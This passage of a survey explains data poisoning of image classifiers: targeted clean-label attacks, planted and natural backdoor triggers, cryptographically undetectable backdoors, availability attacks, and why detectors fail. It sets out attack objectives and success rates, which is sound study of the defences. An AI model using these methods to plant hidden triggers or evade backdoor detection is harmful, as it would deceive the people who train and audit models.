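Feature collision requires the poison to match the target in the victim's own feature space. An attacker who does not know the victim's network can use substitutes, but a match in one network need not hold in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore relaxed the requirement. Their convex polytope attack places several poisons around the target instead of on top of it. For one substitute network, it minimises

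‖f(t) − Σⱼ aⱼ f(pⱼ)‖², with aⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ aⱼ = 1 and max |pⱼ − bⱼ| ≤ ε.

If this distance reaches zero, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores:

s(t) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(pⱼ).

An average of positive numbers is positive. Any final layer that classifies all the poisons as ships must therefore classify the target as a ship, even if none of the poisons is close to it.

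The researchers tested this on networks whose final layer the victim retrained on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. They used 18 substitute networks to poison five of the pictures, altering each by up to 25.5/255. The attack succeeded about half the time or more against most victim networks, while feature collision never reached 50 percent. When the victim trained all the layers, surrounding the target in the last layer's features almost never worked. Surrounding it in several layers at once raised the success rate above 60 percent, but only for network designs the attacker had used as substitutes.

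The polytope condition is met as soon as the target reaches the edge of the region between the poisons, where a slight difference between networks can put it outside. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) aimed to put the target at the centre instead, which raised success by about 50 percent against some victim networks.

### Matching the gradient

All these methods work best against a network whose features are already fixed. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) attacked networks trained from random starting weights, which begin with no learned features to collide with. If attackers could add the target to the training set with a false label, ordinary training would teach the network the wrong answer. Clean-label attacks don't use false labels, so the attackers alter other pictures to make training on them move the weights in a similar direction.

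Let g_t be the gradient of the loss for the target with the wrong label, and g_p the summed gradient for the poisons with their correct labels. The attack adjusts the poisons to maximise the cosine of the angle between the two:

g_t · g_p / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖).

A training step of size α on the poisons changes the weights by −α g_p. For a small step, the loss for the target's wrong label changes by about −α g_t · g_p. This change is negative whenever the angle between g_t and g_p is below 90 degrees, so training on the correctly labeled poisons also moves the network toward the wrong label for the target.

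The attacker matches the gradients at only one set of weights, those of a network already trained on clean data, but the victim's weights change during training. Geiping and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients as a victim network trained. On average, it stayed below 90 degrees with the poisons and rose above 90 degrees later in training without them. The attack must also account for the random crops and flips that most training programs apply. When the attacker ignored them, they reduced the attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 32.5 percent. Applying similar crops and flips while making the poisons raised it to about 91 percent.

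| Attack | What the victim trains | Poisoned share | Amplitude | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Last layer, dogs and fish | 1 of 1,801 (0.06%) | 2/255 | 100% |
| Feature collision with blending | All layers, CIFAR-10 | About 50 of 50,000 (0.1%) | 30% blend of the target | About 60% |
| Convex polytope | Last layer, CIFAR-10 | 5 of 500 (1%) | 25.5/255 | About 50% or more on most networks |
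| Gradient matching | Whole network from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 16/255 | 90% |
| Gradient matching | Whole network from scratch, ImageNet | 0.05% | 8/255 | 80% |

In the same from-scratch test on CIFAR-10, with the same share and amplitude, the feature-collision objective succeeded 1.25 percent of the time and the bullseye objective 3.75 percent. The ImageNet result is less precise than it looks because it comes from ten targets, with one network trained for each.

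The poisons all come from the class that the attacker wants as the answer, so they make up a larger share of that class than of the whole collection. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.05 percent of the collection is about half of an average class. CIFAR-10 has 10, so 1 percent of the collection is a tenth of a class.

### What happens when the conditions change

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) argued in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that researchers had tested these attacks under conditions too different for the results to be compared. They reproduced the original set-ups with randomly chosen targets and bases, then changed one condition at a time. Each figure below comes from 100 trials.

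| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 92% | 88% |
| Standard normalisation, crops and flips in earlier training | 42% | 37% |
| No value may change by more than 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Victim uses a different network design | 4% | 16% |
| Earlier training used a different collection | 16% | 100% |
| Target mirrored left to right | 7% | 40% |

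Feature collision lost most of its effectiveness under every change. The convex polytope attack remained effective under the tighter limit and worked even better when the victim model had learned its features from other data. Some of the original "clean" poisons were visibly altered, including an image of a cat that was unrecognisable.

The poisoned share doesn't reliably measure an attacker's effort either. When the researchers kept it at 1 percent but enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 pictures, the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100 to 26 percent, while that of feature collision rose from 46 to 78 percent.

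A benchmark designed for fairer comparisons limits changes to 8/255 per pixel. On CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch with 500 poisons, gradient matching succeeded 26 percent of the time, averaged over three network designs. Feature collision and both polytope attacks stayed below 3 percent. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the bullseye polytope attack succeeded 85 percent of the time if the attacker had the victim's exact feature layers, but 8.5 percent if not. The attacker's knowledge of the network therefore matters a great deal, although many victims start from a public network that anyone can download.

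Newer results are higher. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, followed the benchmark's protocol with 500 poisons and amplitudes of 8, 16 and 22 brightness steps. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded in 15 to 35 percent of trials, bullseye in 95 to 100 percent and gradient matching in 75 to 100 percent. The attacker knew the victim's feature layers or, for gradient matching, its design, which explains only part of the difference from the benchmark's averages. For gradient matching at 8 steps against the same design, ResNet-18, Geiping and colleagues had reported 45 percent over 100 trials, while Han, Atefi and colleagues found 75 percent over 20. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, so the details of training probably matter too.

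### Which pictures are easy targets

An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight networks trained for each of the 900 image-class pairs. The average success rate was 78.94 percent, but 58.67 percent of the pairs succeeded every time and 17.44 percent succeeded less than 40 percent of the time.

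Their main explanation is that a picture is easier to attack if networks classify it inconsistently even without poisoning. They trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often each test picture was classified correctly, checking after every pass through the data as well as at the end of training. Attacks succeeded 47.28 percent of the time on the 50 airplanes that were most consistently classified correctly, and 93.83 percent of the time on the 50 that were least consistently classified correctly. A picture with inconsistent results lies close to a decision boundary for much of training, so a small change can move it across.

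Some of these easy targets were often misclassified even without an attack. Clean networks classified one car correctly less than 3 percent of the time, so the attacker only had to replace one wrong answer with another. A trained network's confidence in its classification of an image is a poor guide to how hard that image is to attack. Attacks aimed at "bird" on airplanes that the network classified correctly with near certainty succeeded about 47 percent of the time for the most consistent pictures and 90 percent for less consistent ones.

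An attack's success rate also depends on the intended wrong class. Attacks on ships succeeded 67 percent of the time for the hardest wrong class and 93 percent for the easiest. To predict such differences without running an attack, Xu and colleagues took a clean network with weights w, computed the gradient g of the loss for the target with the wrong label, and found the smallest step η for which a network with weights w − ηg gives the wrong answer. A smaller step usually meant an easier attack. For ships, the step was 0.119 for the hardest class and 0.085 for the easiest, but for horses the order was reversed.

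Adding more poisons does not make every target easy to attack. In one test, increasing the poisoned share of the training data from 1 to 5 percent raised the success rate for the ten most consistent pictures only from 64 to 73 percent. For the ten least consistent, the success rate was still 70 percent with a poisoned share of 0.1 percent.

Consistency predicts an attack's success much better at the extremes than in between. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with success was only −0.14 for gradient matching but −0.51 for the bullseye attack. The pattern broke down on TinyImageNet, a collection with 200 classes. For one pair of classes, gradient matching succeeded 66 percent of the time on the most consistent pictures and 25 percent on the least consistent. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training pictures per class were too few for stable predictions.

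### What the victim sees

Geiping and colleagues imagine a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker has altered a few training pictures so that the system will pass one particular suitcase as safe. The altered pictures look normal and carry correct labels, and the system performs as expected in testing.

In practice, a camera's picture of the suitcase would differ from the attacker's, and the results for mirrored targets suggest that this could defeat many attacks, though not necessarily all. Koh and Liang made an invisible change to a single training picture, and the network misclassified 16 of 30 photographs of one dog in different poses and places. This was again the easy case, with frozen features and two classes.

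Inspecting the training pictures is unlikely to help much. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. Automatic screening for unusual pictures did little better against gradient matching. In a CIFAR-10 class with 2,000 poisons among its 5,000 pictures, Geiping and colleagues removed the 500 that looked most unusual in feature space. This caught 248 poisons, while removing 500 at random would have caught about 200.

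Accuracy is not a useful warning sign either. In the CIFAR-10 tests of gradient matching, clean and poisoned networks both scored about 92 percent, usually within 0.2 percentage points of each other. If the target is one of 10,000 test pictures, misreading it lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, and if it is not in the test set, the score does not change. Sending low-confidence cases to a person would not reliably catch the error, because a poisoned network can give its wrong answer with very high confidence, as it did in the dog and fish experiment.

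## Hidden triggers, and why they can look like ordinary features

Targeted poisoning makes a network misclassify one picture that the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor lets the attacker choose the picture later, because the network learns to assign one particular class to almost any picture that contains the trigger.

### How a network learns a trigger

Suppose an attacker picks 500 CIFAR-10 training pictures at random, puts a small red square in the corner of each and labels them all "dog". About 450 of them show something else, such as a horse or a ship. The network can't learn these labels from what the pictures show, because thousands of ordinary horse and ship pictures are labelled correctly. Raising the "dog" score wherever the square appears lowers the loss on all 450 pictures at once, which is easier than memorising them one by one. No picture with a square has any other label,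 so no training example counteracts this change.

The square is therefore excellent evidence for the label. Only 10 percent of all the pictures show dogs, but every picture with a square is labelled "dog". From the 450 pictures that have a square but don't show a dog, the network also learns to follow the square when it conflicts with the content. The other 49,500 pictures are unchanged, so accuracy on clean test pictures barely changes.

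In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) put a red square on 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, gave them all the same label, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the collection. The more poisoned pictures a network was trained on, the more strongly it gave that label to pictures with the square. The number of poisoned pictures did not affect its output on clean ones.

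### From visible stickers to faint patterns

The attack that made backdoors widely known used triggers anyone could see. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and accepts the result if it does well on held-out pictures. A dishonest company can add pictures with a trigger and a false label to the training data. In one experiment, the trigger was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. The network classified more than 90 percent of the marked stop signs as speed limits, while its accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 1 percent. The backdoor partly survived after the network was retrained to read Swedish signs instead of American ones, and the network still did 25 percent worse on average when the trigger was present.

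Khaddaj and colleagues repeated the false-label attack on CIFAR-10 with small visible marks. In one test with 5 percent of the training pictures poisoned, the network classified 86.2 percent of clean test pictures correctly, but only 10.7 percent of the same pictures with the trigger added. A perfect attack would leave about 10 percent classified correctly, because a tenth of the pictures belong to the attacker's class.

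Anyone who checks the labels can spot a horse labelled "dog". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) avoided this by poisoning only pictures that already had the label the attacker wanted. But a network can recognise an ordinary dog without the trigger, so they used adversarial perturbations or a generative model to make the pictures harder to classify, which made the trigger easier to learn than the ordinary features. *HaS-Nets* (2020), which tested a defence against this attack, poisoned a quarter of the target class, or 2.5 percent of CIFAR-10. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 93 percent of the time.

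Making pictures harder to classify seems to make the attack much stronger. In tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, a correct-label attack with a poisoned share of 5 percent lowered accuracy on triggered pictures to 41.9 percent with adversarial perturbations and to 71.7 percent without them. The tests used several kinds of trigger, so the comparison is rough.

By 2026 a faint pattern on a handful of correctly labelled pictures was enough. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, looked for a pattern that would stand out as much as possible from the natural variation between photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so they looked for the pattern that departs most from this. In their simplified model of images, it maximises

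λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the change at pixel i, between −1 and 1, λ and β are positive constants, and the first sum runs over all pairs of adjacent pixels. A pair contributes most when one pixel goes fully up and the other fully down. A checkerboard of single pixels achieves this for every pair at once, and only its mirror image in brightness does equally well. The attacker needs no model, no training pictures and no optimisation to work this out.

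Yang and colleagues added the checkerboard at 10/255 to 20 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, or 0.04 percent. The network then assigned 95.7 percent of test pictures with the pattern to the attacker's class. With only one poisoned training picture, it did so for 74.4 percent. Networks trained on clean data assigned pictures with the pattern to that class at most 5.2 percent of the time, so they had no strong response to it without poisoning. The attack was weaker on a small vision transformer, a different type of network, where 20 poisoned pictures produced a rate of 35.8 percent. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, the attack needed 520 poisoned pictures at 16/255 to reach 83.8 percent, which is 0.4 percent of the collection but 40 percent of the target class.

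The trigger need not appear in the training data. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), Dao, Doan and Wong perturbed 30 correctly labelled face photographs, 0.29 percent of the training data, by up to 16/255. They chose the perturbations so that training on these photographs had about the same effect as training on mislabelled photographs of another person in sunglasses. Afterwards the network misidentified up to 99 percent of photographs of that person in real sunglasses. This figure may be somewhat too high, because half of the test photographs had also been used to design the perturbations. The attacker also had to know the design of the victim's network or prepare the perturbations on several designs together. With a tennis ball as the trigger, perturbations prepared on a single design succeeded 81.5 percent of the time against that design but at most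 0.4 percent of the time against three others.

### Why a planted trigger can pass for a natural feature

Many defences treat poisoned pictures as outliers and try to remove them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no such method can work in general. Their argument goes as follows:

1. The idea of removing outliers comes from robust statistics, where most of the data follow a known type of distribution and an adversary has chosen the rest. The guarantees depend on that knowledge. If measurements should follow a bell curve, for example, a cluster of values far from the centre is suspect.
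2. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. There is no formula for how often a cat should wear a hat, or how many tennis balls a collection should contain.
3. An attacker can use a plausible object as the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then pushed the network's answer towards "cat".
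4. The same collection could have come about innocently, if the photographers had simply met many cats in hats.
5. A method that examines only the collection has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

Randomizing the detection method doesn't help the defender either. If a method flags this collection with probability q, it misses the attack with probability 1 − q and raises a false alarm in the innocent case with probability q. The two error rates always add up to 1, as they would if the defender guessed by tossing a coin.

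Sometimes the attacker does not have to change the training data. A tennis ball in a picture makes ordinary ImageNet networks likely to answer "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that such an object would count as a backdoor trigger by most definitions.

Some real triggers may still be detectable. The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, and somebody who knows how cameras work may find a checkerboard of single pixels suspicious. But such judgements rely on knowledge from outside the collection. A record of who supplied each picture, or a second collection from elsewhere, could also help distinguish the two histories.

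### What existing defences take for granted

Every defence must make assumptions, because detection is impossible without them. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four families of defence. Each relies on its own assumption, and each assumption can fail.

| What the defence relies on | Hidden assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separation in feature space | Poisoned pictures lie apart from clean ones | The attacker designs poisons that blend in |
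| The form of the trigger | The trigger is small or has some other known form | The trigger is a large, ordinary object such as a hat |
| The effect on accuracy | Training on poisoned pictures does not improve accuracy on clean ones | The poisons have correct labels and still teach the network something useful |
| The structure of the clean data | Features found in many pictures are enough for good accuracy | The network also needs rare features, which a defence of this type may discard with the poisons |

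### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as anything a picture either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the average output on pictures with the feature when exactly k training pictures have it. The output here is the score for the picture's label minus the highest other score. The strength of the feature is then the effect of one more example:

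s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A few extra photographs of a rare dog breed may help the network a great deal with that breed, whereas a few more pictures with grass in them change little. A successful trigger must also have a large effect. The network rarely gives the attacker's answer without poisons and usually gives it with all p of them, so g(0) is low and g(p) is high. At some point between 0 and p, adding a poison must therefore raise the output noticeably. If another feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

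To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. They used the results to estimate how much each training picture raises or lowers the output on every other picture. They assumed that these effects simply add up. The strength of a feature is then approximately

the average effect, on pictures with the feature, of a training picture that has it, minus the average effect of one that lacks it.

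Poisoned pictures should form a group whose members strongly support one another's labels. If p, the number of poisons, is known, the method looks for the group of that size with the greatest estimated strength. The researchers prove that this group consists of exactly the poisoned pictures if

δ > 2pC √e n^(1/4),

where δ is the margin by which the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in p pictures, n is the number of training pictures, e is the average squared error of the additive estimate, and C is a constant. A better estimate therefore allows the method to find a trigger with a smaller lead. The proof establishes only that a suitable C exists, so the condition is hard to check for a real collection.

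In practice, p is unknown and an exact search takes too long. The researchers tried several group sizes, improved random groups by swapping pictures in and out, and removed the pictures that turned up most often. They tested this on eight attacks. After retraining, accuracy on triggered pictures was between 83 and 85 percent in every case, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. They usually removed 10 percent of the training pictures, so when 1.5 percent were poisoned, at least 85 percent of the removed pictures had not been poisoned.

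A competing defence, which assumes that poisons do not improve accuracy on clean pictures, did slightly better on six of the eight attacks. It did worse on the other two, where the poisons had correct labels and no adversarial perturbations. Its assumption is least plausible for these two attacks, because their poisoned pictures are still good examples of their class.

The strongest-feature assumption failed in one test, where 5 percent of the pictures were poisoned. A random half of CIFAR-10 contained about 1,250 poisons, and the network learned the trigger so well from these that one more made almost no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. A random poisoned picture had a higher estimated strength than a random clean one only 60.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the researchers trained on random samples of 30 percent instead, this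 rose to 99.3 percent. They could see the problem because they knew which pictures they had poisoned, but a real defender would not know this and would have to try several sample sizes.

Even when the method works, it finds strong features, whether or not an attacker planted them. It could flag a harmless group of pictures with tennis balls if these had the largest effect. This is a drawback for someone looking for an attacker, but less of one for someone who wants to know what a network relies on.

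### Attacks that change only the labels

An attacker can also turn an existing feature into a trigger without changing any training photographs. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) considers a company that collects its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them. If the outsiders give every photograph taken on a cloudy day the same false label, the network may learn to associate clouds with that label.

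The experiments used a less visible feature. The attacker multiplied the nine pixels in the bottom right corner of each CIFAR-10 picture by a fixed set of random weights and added the results, then gave the 5 percent of pictures with the highest totals a label of the attacker's choice. These pictures came from many classes, so the false labels looked much like ordinary labelling mistakes.

A network trained on this collection gave the attacker's answer for 89.9 percent of test pictures that naturally had a high enough total. For other pictures, the attacker slightly changed the corner pixels to raise the total, which worked 48.2 percent of the time. When only 2 percent of the training pictures had false labels, most altered test pictures failed to activate the backdoor. More complicated random alterations of pictures during training might also disrupt the attack, according to the paper.

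Later work reduced the loss of accuracy on clean pictures to less than 1 percent. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, used a generative network to search for natural features that would make good triggers.

Such attacks change only the labels, so searching the pictures for signs of tampering won't reveal them. The same thing could happen by accident, for instance if an annotator mislabelled most of the pictures from a particular camera.

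### Triggers in networks that nobody attacked

Networks trained on clean data have exploitable triggers too. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 normally trained models from the internet, most of them image classifiers. They found at least one such natural backdoor in every model and 315 in total. Existing scanners, which look for planted backdoors, found at most 65. In one ImageNet network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9 percent of the picture, changed the network's answer to the same class for 93.8 percent of the 50,000 validation pictures. The planted trigger they compared it with was about five times as large.

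The researchers attribute natural backdoors mainly to the contents of the training datasets, and to a lesser extent to network designs and training procedures. Their search required access to the trained model, and many of the patches were patterns tuned to exploit it. These patches resemble adversarial perturbations that work on many images, so they need not correspond to anything a person would recognise in the data. Clean networks responded little to the checkerboard, which shows that they do not react to every possible trigger. Still, a working trigger does not prove that somebody planted it.

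### Can anyone tell the two apart?

False alarms of this kind were a practical problem in TrojAI, a US government research agency's competition to find backdoored networks. In its second round, up to 40 percent of the 552 clean networks had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. One leading scanner wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks when it searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels.

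In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried to separate natural triggers from planted ones. In one example, a clean network distinguishes hummingbirds from juncos. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels resembling a junco's eye and beak made it misclassify 78 percent of hummingbird pictures as juncos. This trigger consists of features that distinguish the two birds, unlike a planted trigger such as a purple polygon on a traffic sign.

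Their method turns this difference into a test:

1. Take clean pictures of two classes and find the smallest set of internal units that separates them. Copying the values of these units from one class to the other must change the network's answer in both directions.
2. Take a trigger that another scanner has found, and identify in the same way the units that separate pictures with the trigger from pictures without it.
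3. If the two sets largely overlap, treat the trigger as natural. If they do not, treat it as planted.

On thousands of competition networks, this removed 78 to 100 percent of one scanner's false alarms and raised its overall accuracy by 17 to 41 percent. However, it also increased missed backdoors by up to 30 percent.

This success is compatible with the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues, because EX-RAY uses outside information. It needs a small set of pictures known to be clean and assumes that a planted trigger differs from the features that normally separate the classes. That assumption fails if an attacker uses a genuine feature of the target class as the trigger. If all the available cat pictures came from the collection with the added hats, the hat could look like a natural difference between cats and other animals.

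### When the trainer is dishonest

A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor far more thoroughly without corrupting any data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a trainer can plant one by running a standard algorithm on clean data and tampering only with its random numbers. For two simple types of model, the paper proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with access to the weights and the training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this kind of result to deep networks with a fixed random first layer, though its backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output instead of making small changes alter the answer. Neither result carries over to poisoned labels. *Poisoning-Based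 Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that if an attacker can teach a network a trigger through labels alone, a defender with as many correctly marked examples of triggered and untriggered inputs can learn to recognize the trigger by running the same training procedure. The proof assumes the defender already has those examples, which are hard to get when nobody knows what the trigger is.

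## Training sets altered so that models learn nothing useful

An availability attack ruins a network's accuracy on ordinary pictures, whereas a network with a backdoor works normally until somebody shows it the trigger. As with the driving footage described earlier, the attacker is often the data's owner, who alters every picture slightly before publishing it. The labels stay correct, and the owner keeps the originals.

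### A two-level problem and two cheap substitutes

The owner wants perturbations that make the loss on clean pictures as large as possible after somebody has trained a network on the altered ones. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write this as two nested problems:

maximise over δ the average over clean (x, y) of L(f(x; θ(δ)), y),

where θ(δ) minimises Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) and no value in any δᵢ exceeds ε.

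The second line is ordinary training on the altered pictures, which produces the weights θ(δ). The first line measures how badly a model with those weights performs on clean pictures. For a simple classifier like the one Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2012, an attacker can solve the inner problem exactly. The problem is much harder for a deep network, because its final weights depend on the perturbations through the whole training run. To learn how one pixel affects the result, the owner would have to trace its influence through tens of thousands of training steps, and repeat this after every adjustment to the perturbations.

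*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) replaced this with an easier problem that ignores the clean test pictures:

minimise over both δ and θ the average of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

To make error-minimising noise, the owner starts with an untrained network and trains it for a few steps on the altered pictures. The owner then adjusts the perturbations to lower the training loss further, and repeats both steps until the network fits almost all the pictures. The noise is meant to bring the loss so close to zero that the network has nothing left to learn. If the perturbation alone makes the network classify a picture as "dog" with high confidence, the gradient is tiny and the dog in the picture barely affects the weights. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise scored 19.9 percent on clean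 test pictures when each picture had its own perturbation, and 16.4 percent when all pictures of a class shared one.

Fowl and colleagues found a substitute that needs even less machinery. They trained a network on clean pictures, fixed its weights at θ*, and attacked every training picture in the ordinary way:

maximise over δ Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ).

The adversarial examples were made with 250 steps of projected gradient descent and published under their true labels. In a class-targeted variant, all the pictures in a class were perturbed towards the same wrong class, for instance every hen towards "ostrich".

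### Adversarial examples under their true labels

The table gives the accuracy of newly trained ResNet-18 networks on clean pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.52% | Not reported |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
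| Adversarial, class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Adversarial perturbations pushed accuracy on CIFAR-10 below the 10 percent expected from guessing, while random noise with the same limit lowered it by only 4 percentage points. Four other network designs scored between 6 and 11 percent, so the owner did not need to know which one the trainer would use. On ImageNet, the class-targeted variant lowered accuracy far more than the untargeted one. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push pictures from many classes towards the same few wrong ones, so the perturbation is a poor guide to the label. The targeted variant uses a fixed wrong class for each true class, which lets a model reliably predict the label from the perturbation.

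A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 set classified 99.99 percent of its altered training pictures correctly, but only 6.16 percent of the same pictures without the perturbations. It had learned to associate the faint patterns with the wrong classes. When the training set contained dogs perturbed towards "cat" but labelled "dog", the network learned to associate cat patterns with the label "dog", and so misclassified clean cats as dogs.

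The researchers checked this with the relabelling method from the 2019 experiment, so a picture of a dog altered towards "cat" was now labelled "cat". Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 6.25 to 75.69 percent. A trainer can't use this as a remedy, because the new labels come from the owner's network.

Alternatively, the labels may have carried knowledge from the first network to the second. Fowl and colleagues tested this by having their CIFAR-10 network label photographs of house numbers. Training on those photographs and labels did not produce comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10. But house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and Wallace had reached 49.7 percent by training on unperturbed CIFAR-10 pictures with wrong labels. Some of the 75.69 percent may therefore come from the labels.

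### Why a few clean pictures prevent most of the damage

Fowl and colleagues mixed clean CIFAR-10 pictures with pictures altered at 8/255 and found that having some altered pictures in a collection does not necessarily ruin a model trained on it.

| Clean share of the collection | Trained on the clean part alone | Trained on the whole mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
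| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

When one picture in ten was clean, the altered pictures even helped the model a little. An owner has to alter nearly every example to lower a model's overall accuracy this much.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, explain this with gradients. Let α be the poisoned share, g_u the average gradient on the altered pictures and g_c the average gradient on the clean ones. A small training step of size η changes the loss on the clean pictures by about

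−η g_c · [α g_u + (1 − α) g_c].

If the two gradients are perpendicular, g_c · g_u is zero and the change in the clean loss is −η(1 − α)‖g_c‖². With nine tenths of the pictures altered, each step still lowers the clean loss, but by only a tenth as much. In the experiments, accuracy dropped sharply only when more than 80 percent of the pictures were altered. Networks trained on the clean part alone lost accuracy at the same point, so the main cause was a shortage of clean pictures.

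The gradients cannot always be perpendicular, because some perturbations lower accuracy even when the altered pictures are mixed with clean ones. When 10 percent of the pictures were clean and the rest had the autoregressive patterns of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, explained below, training on the whole set gave 76.13 percent accuracy, while training on only the clean pictures gave 81.01 percent. With 5 percent clean pictures, the figures were 62.69 and 74.97 percent. Both mixtures still gave far higher accuracy than the 11.75 percent reached with no clean pictures.

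Overall accuracy can also hide severe damage to individual classes. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, added error-minimising noise to every training picture of a single CIFAR-10 class, a tenth of the collection. The network recognised 2.4 percent of clean test pictures from that class and 94.6 percent from the other nine. In a collection of faces of 10,575 people, they used synthetic patterns to alter the pictures of only 50 people. The network identified those 50 people 13.6 percent of the time and the others more than 80 percent of the time. The damage therefore depends on the share of a class that is altered, and a pattern that covers a whole class can severely reduce accuracy on it even if the class is a very small part of the collection.

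### How a faint pattern becomes a shortcut

Error-minimising noise and adversarial perturbations both ruin accuracy when added to training data, although the first lowers the training loss and the second raises it, at least for the network used to make them. Yu and colleagues looked for something the two have in common. They gave each perturbation the label of its picture and fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone. It correctly classified 91.5 percent of the untargeted adversarial perturbations and all of the error-minimising ones, the class-targeted adversarial ones and those from two other attacks. The same kind of classifier, fitted to clean pictures, correctly classified only 49.9 percent of those same pictures.

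The perturbations are almost linearly separable, so a weighted sum of the pixel values is enough to tell the classes apart. A network can learn such a sum much more easily than the shape of a dog. Once it has, the loss is low on every training picture, so further training does little to teach it anything else.

To test whether simple patterns are enough, Yu and colleagues made some without using a network or pictures. They assigned each class a corner of a many-dimensional cube, drew random points around each corner, and enlarged every coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. They then scaled the patterns down to an average size of at most 6 brightness steps and added them to the pictures. This took less than three seconds for all of CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for the other two methods. Training on the altered pictures reduced accuracy from 94.69 to 13.54 percent, which is lower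 than with error-minimising noise.

A short calculation shows how a pattern can be too faint to see and still be easy to learn. Let s be a fixed list of 3,072 values, each +1 or −1, and suppose that the owner adds εs to every picture of one class, with ε = 8/255. A linear classifier can add up the pixel values with the signs in s:

s · (x + εs) = s · x + εn.

As in the earlier linear example, εn is about 96, and s · x has a standard deviation of σ√n, or about 14, if pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation σ of 0.25. The pattern therefore stands out by

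εn / (σ√n) = ε√n / σ ≈ 7 standard deviations.

The shift at any single pixel is only an eighth of a standard deviation. When all the pixels are combined, a threshold halfway between the two averages would misclassify about one picture in 4,000, assuming a bell-shaped distribution.

Real pixels are not independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the true figure depends on the pattern. Suppose pictures consisted of 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and all the values in a block, in all three colours, rose and fell together. For a pattern that is constant within each block, the standard deviation would be 192 instead of 14, and the pattern would stand out by only half a standard deviation. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel would stand out by more than 7 standard deviations, because the similarities between neighbours cancel. The checkerboard trigger described earlier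 relies on this cancellation. Patches can still work in real photographs, perhaps because they have sharp borders in fixed places, where photographs seldom have them.

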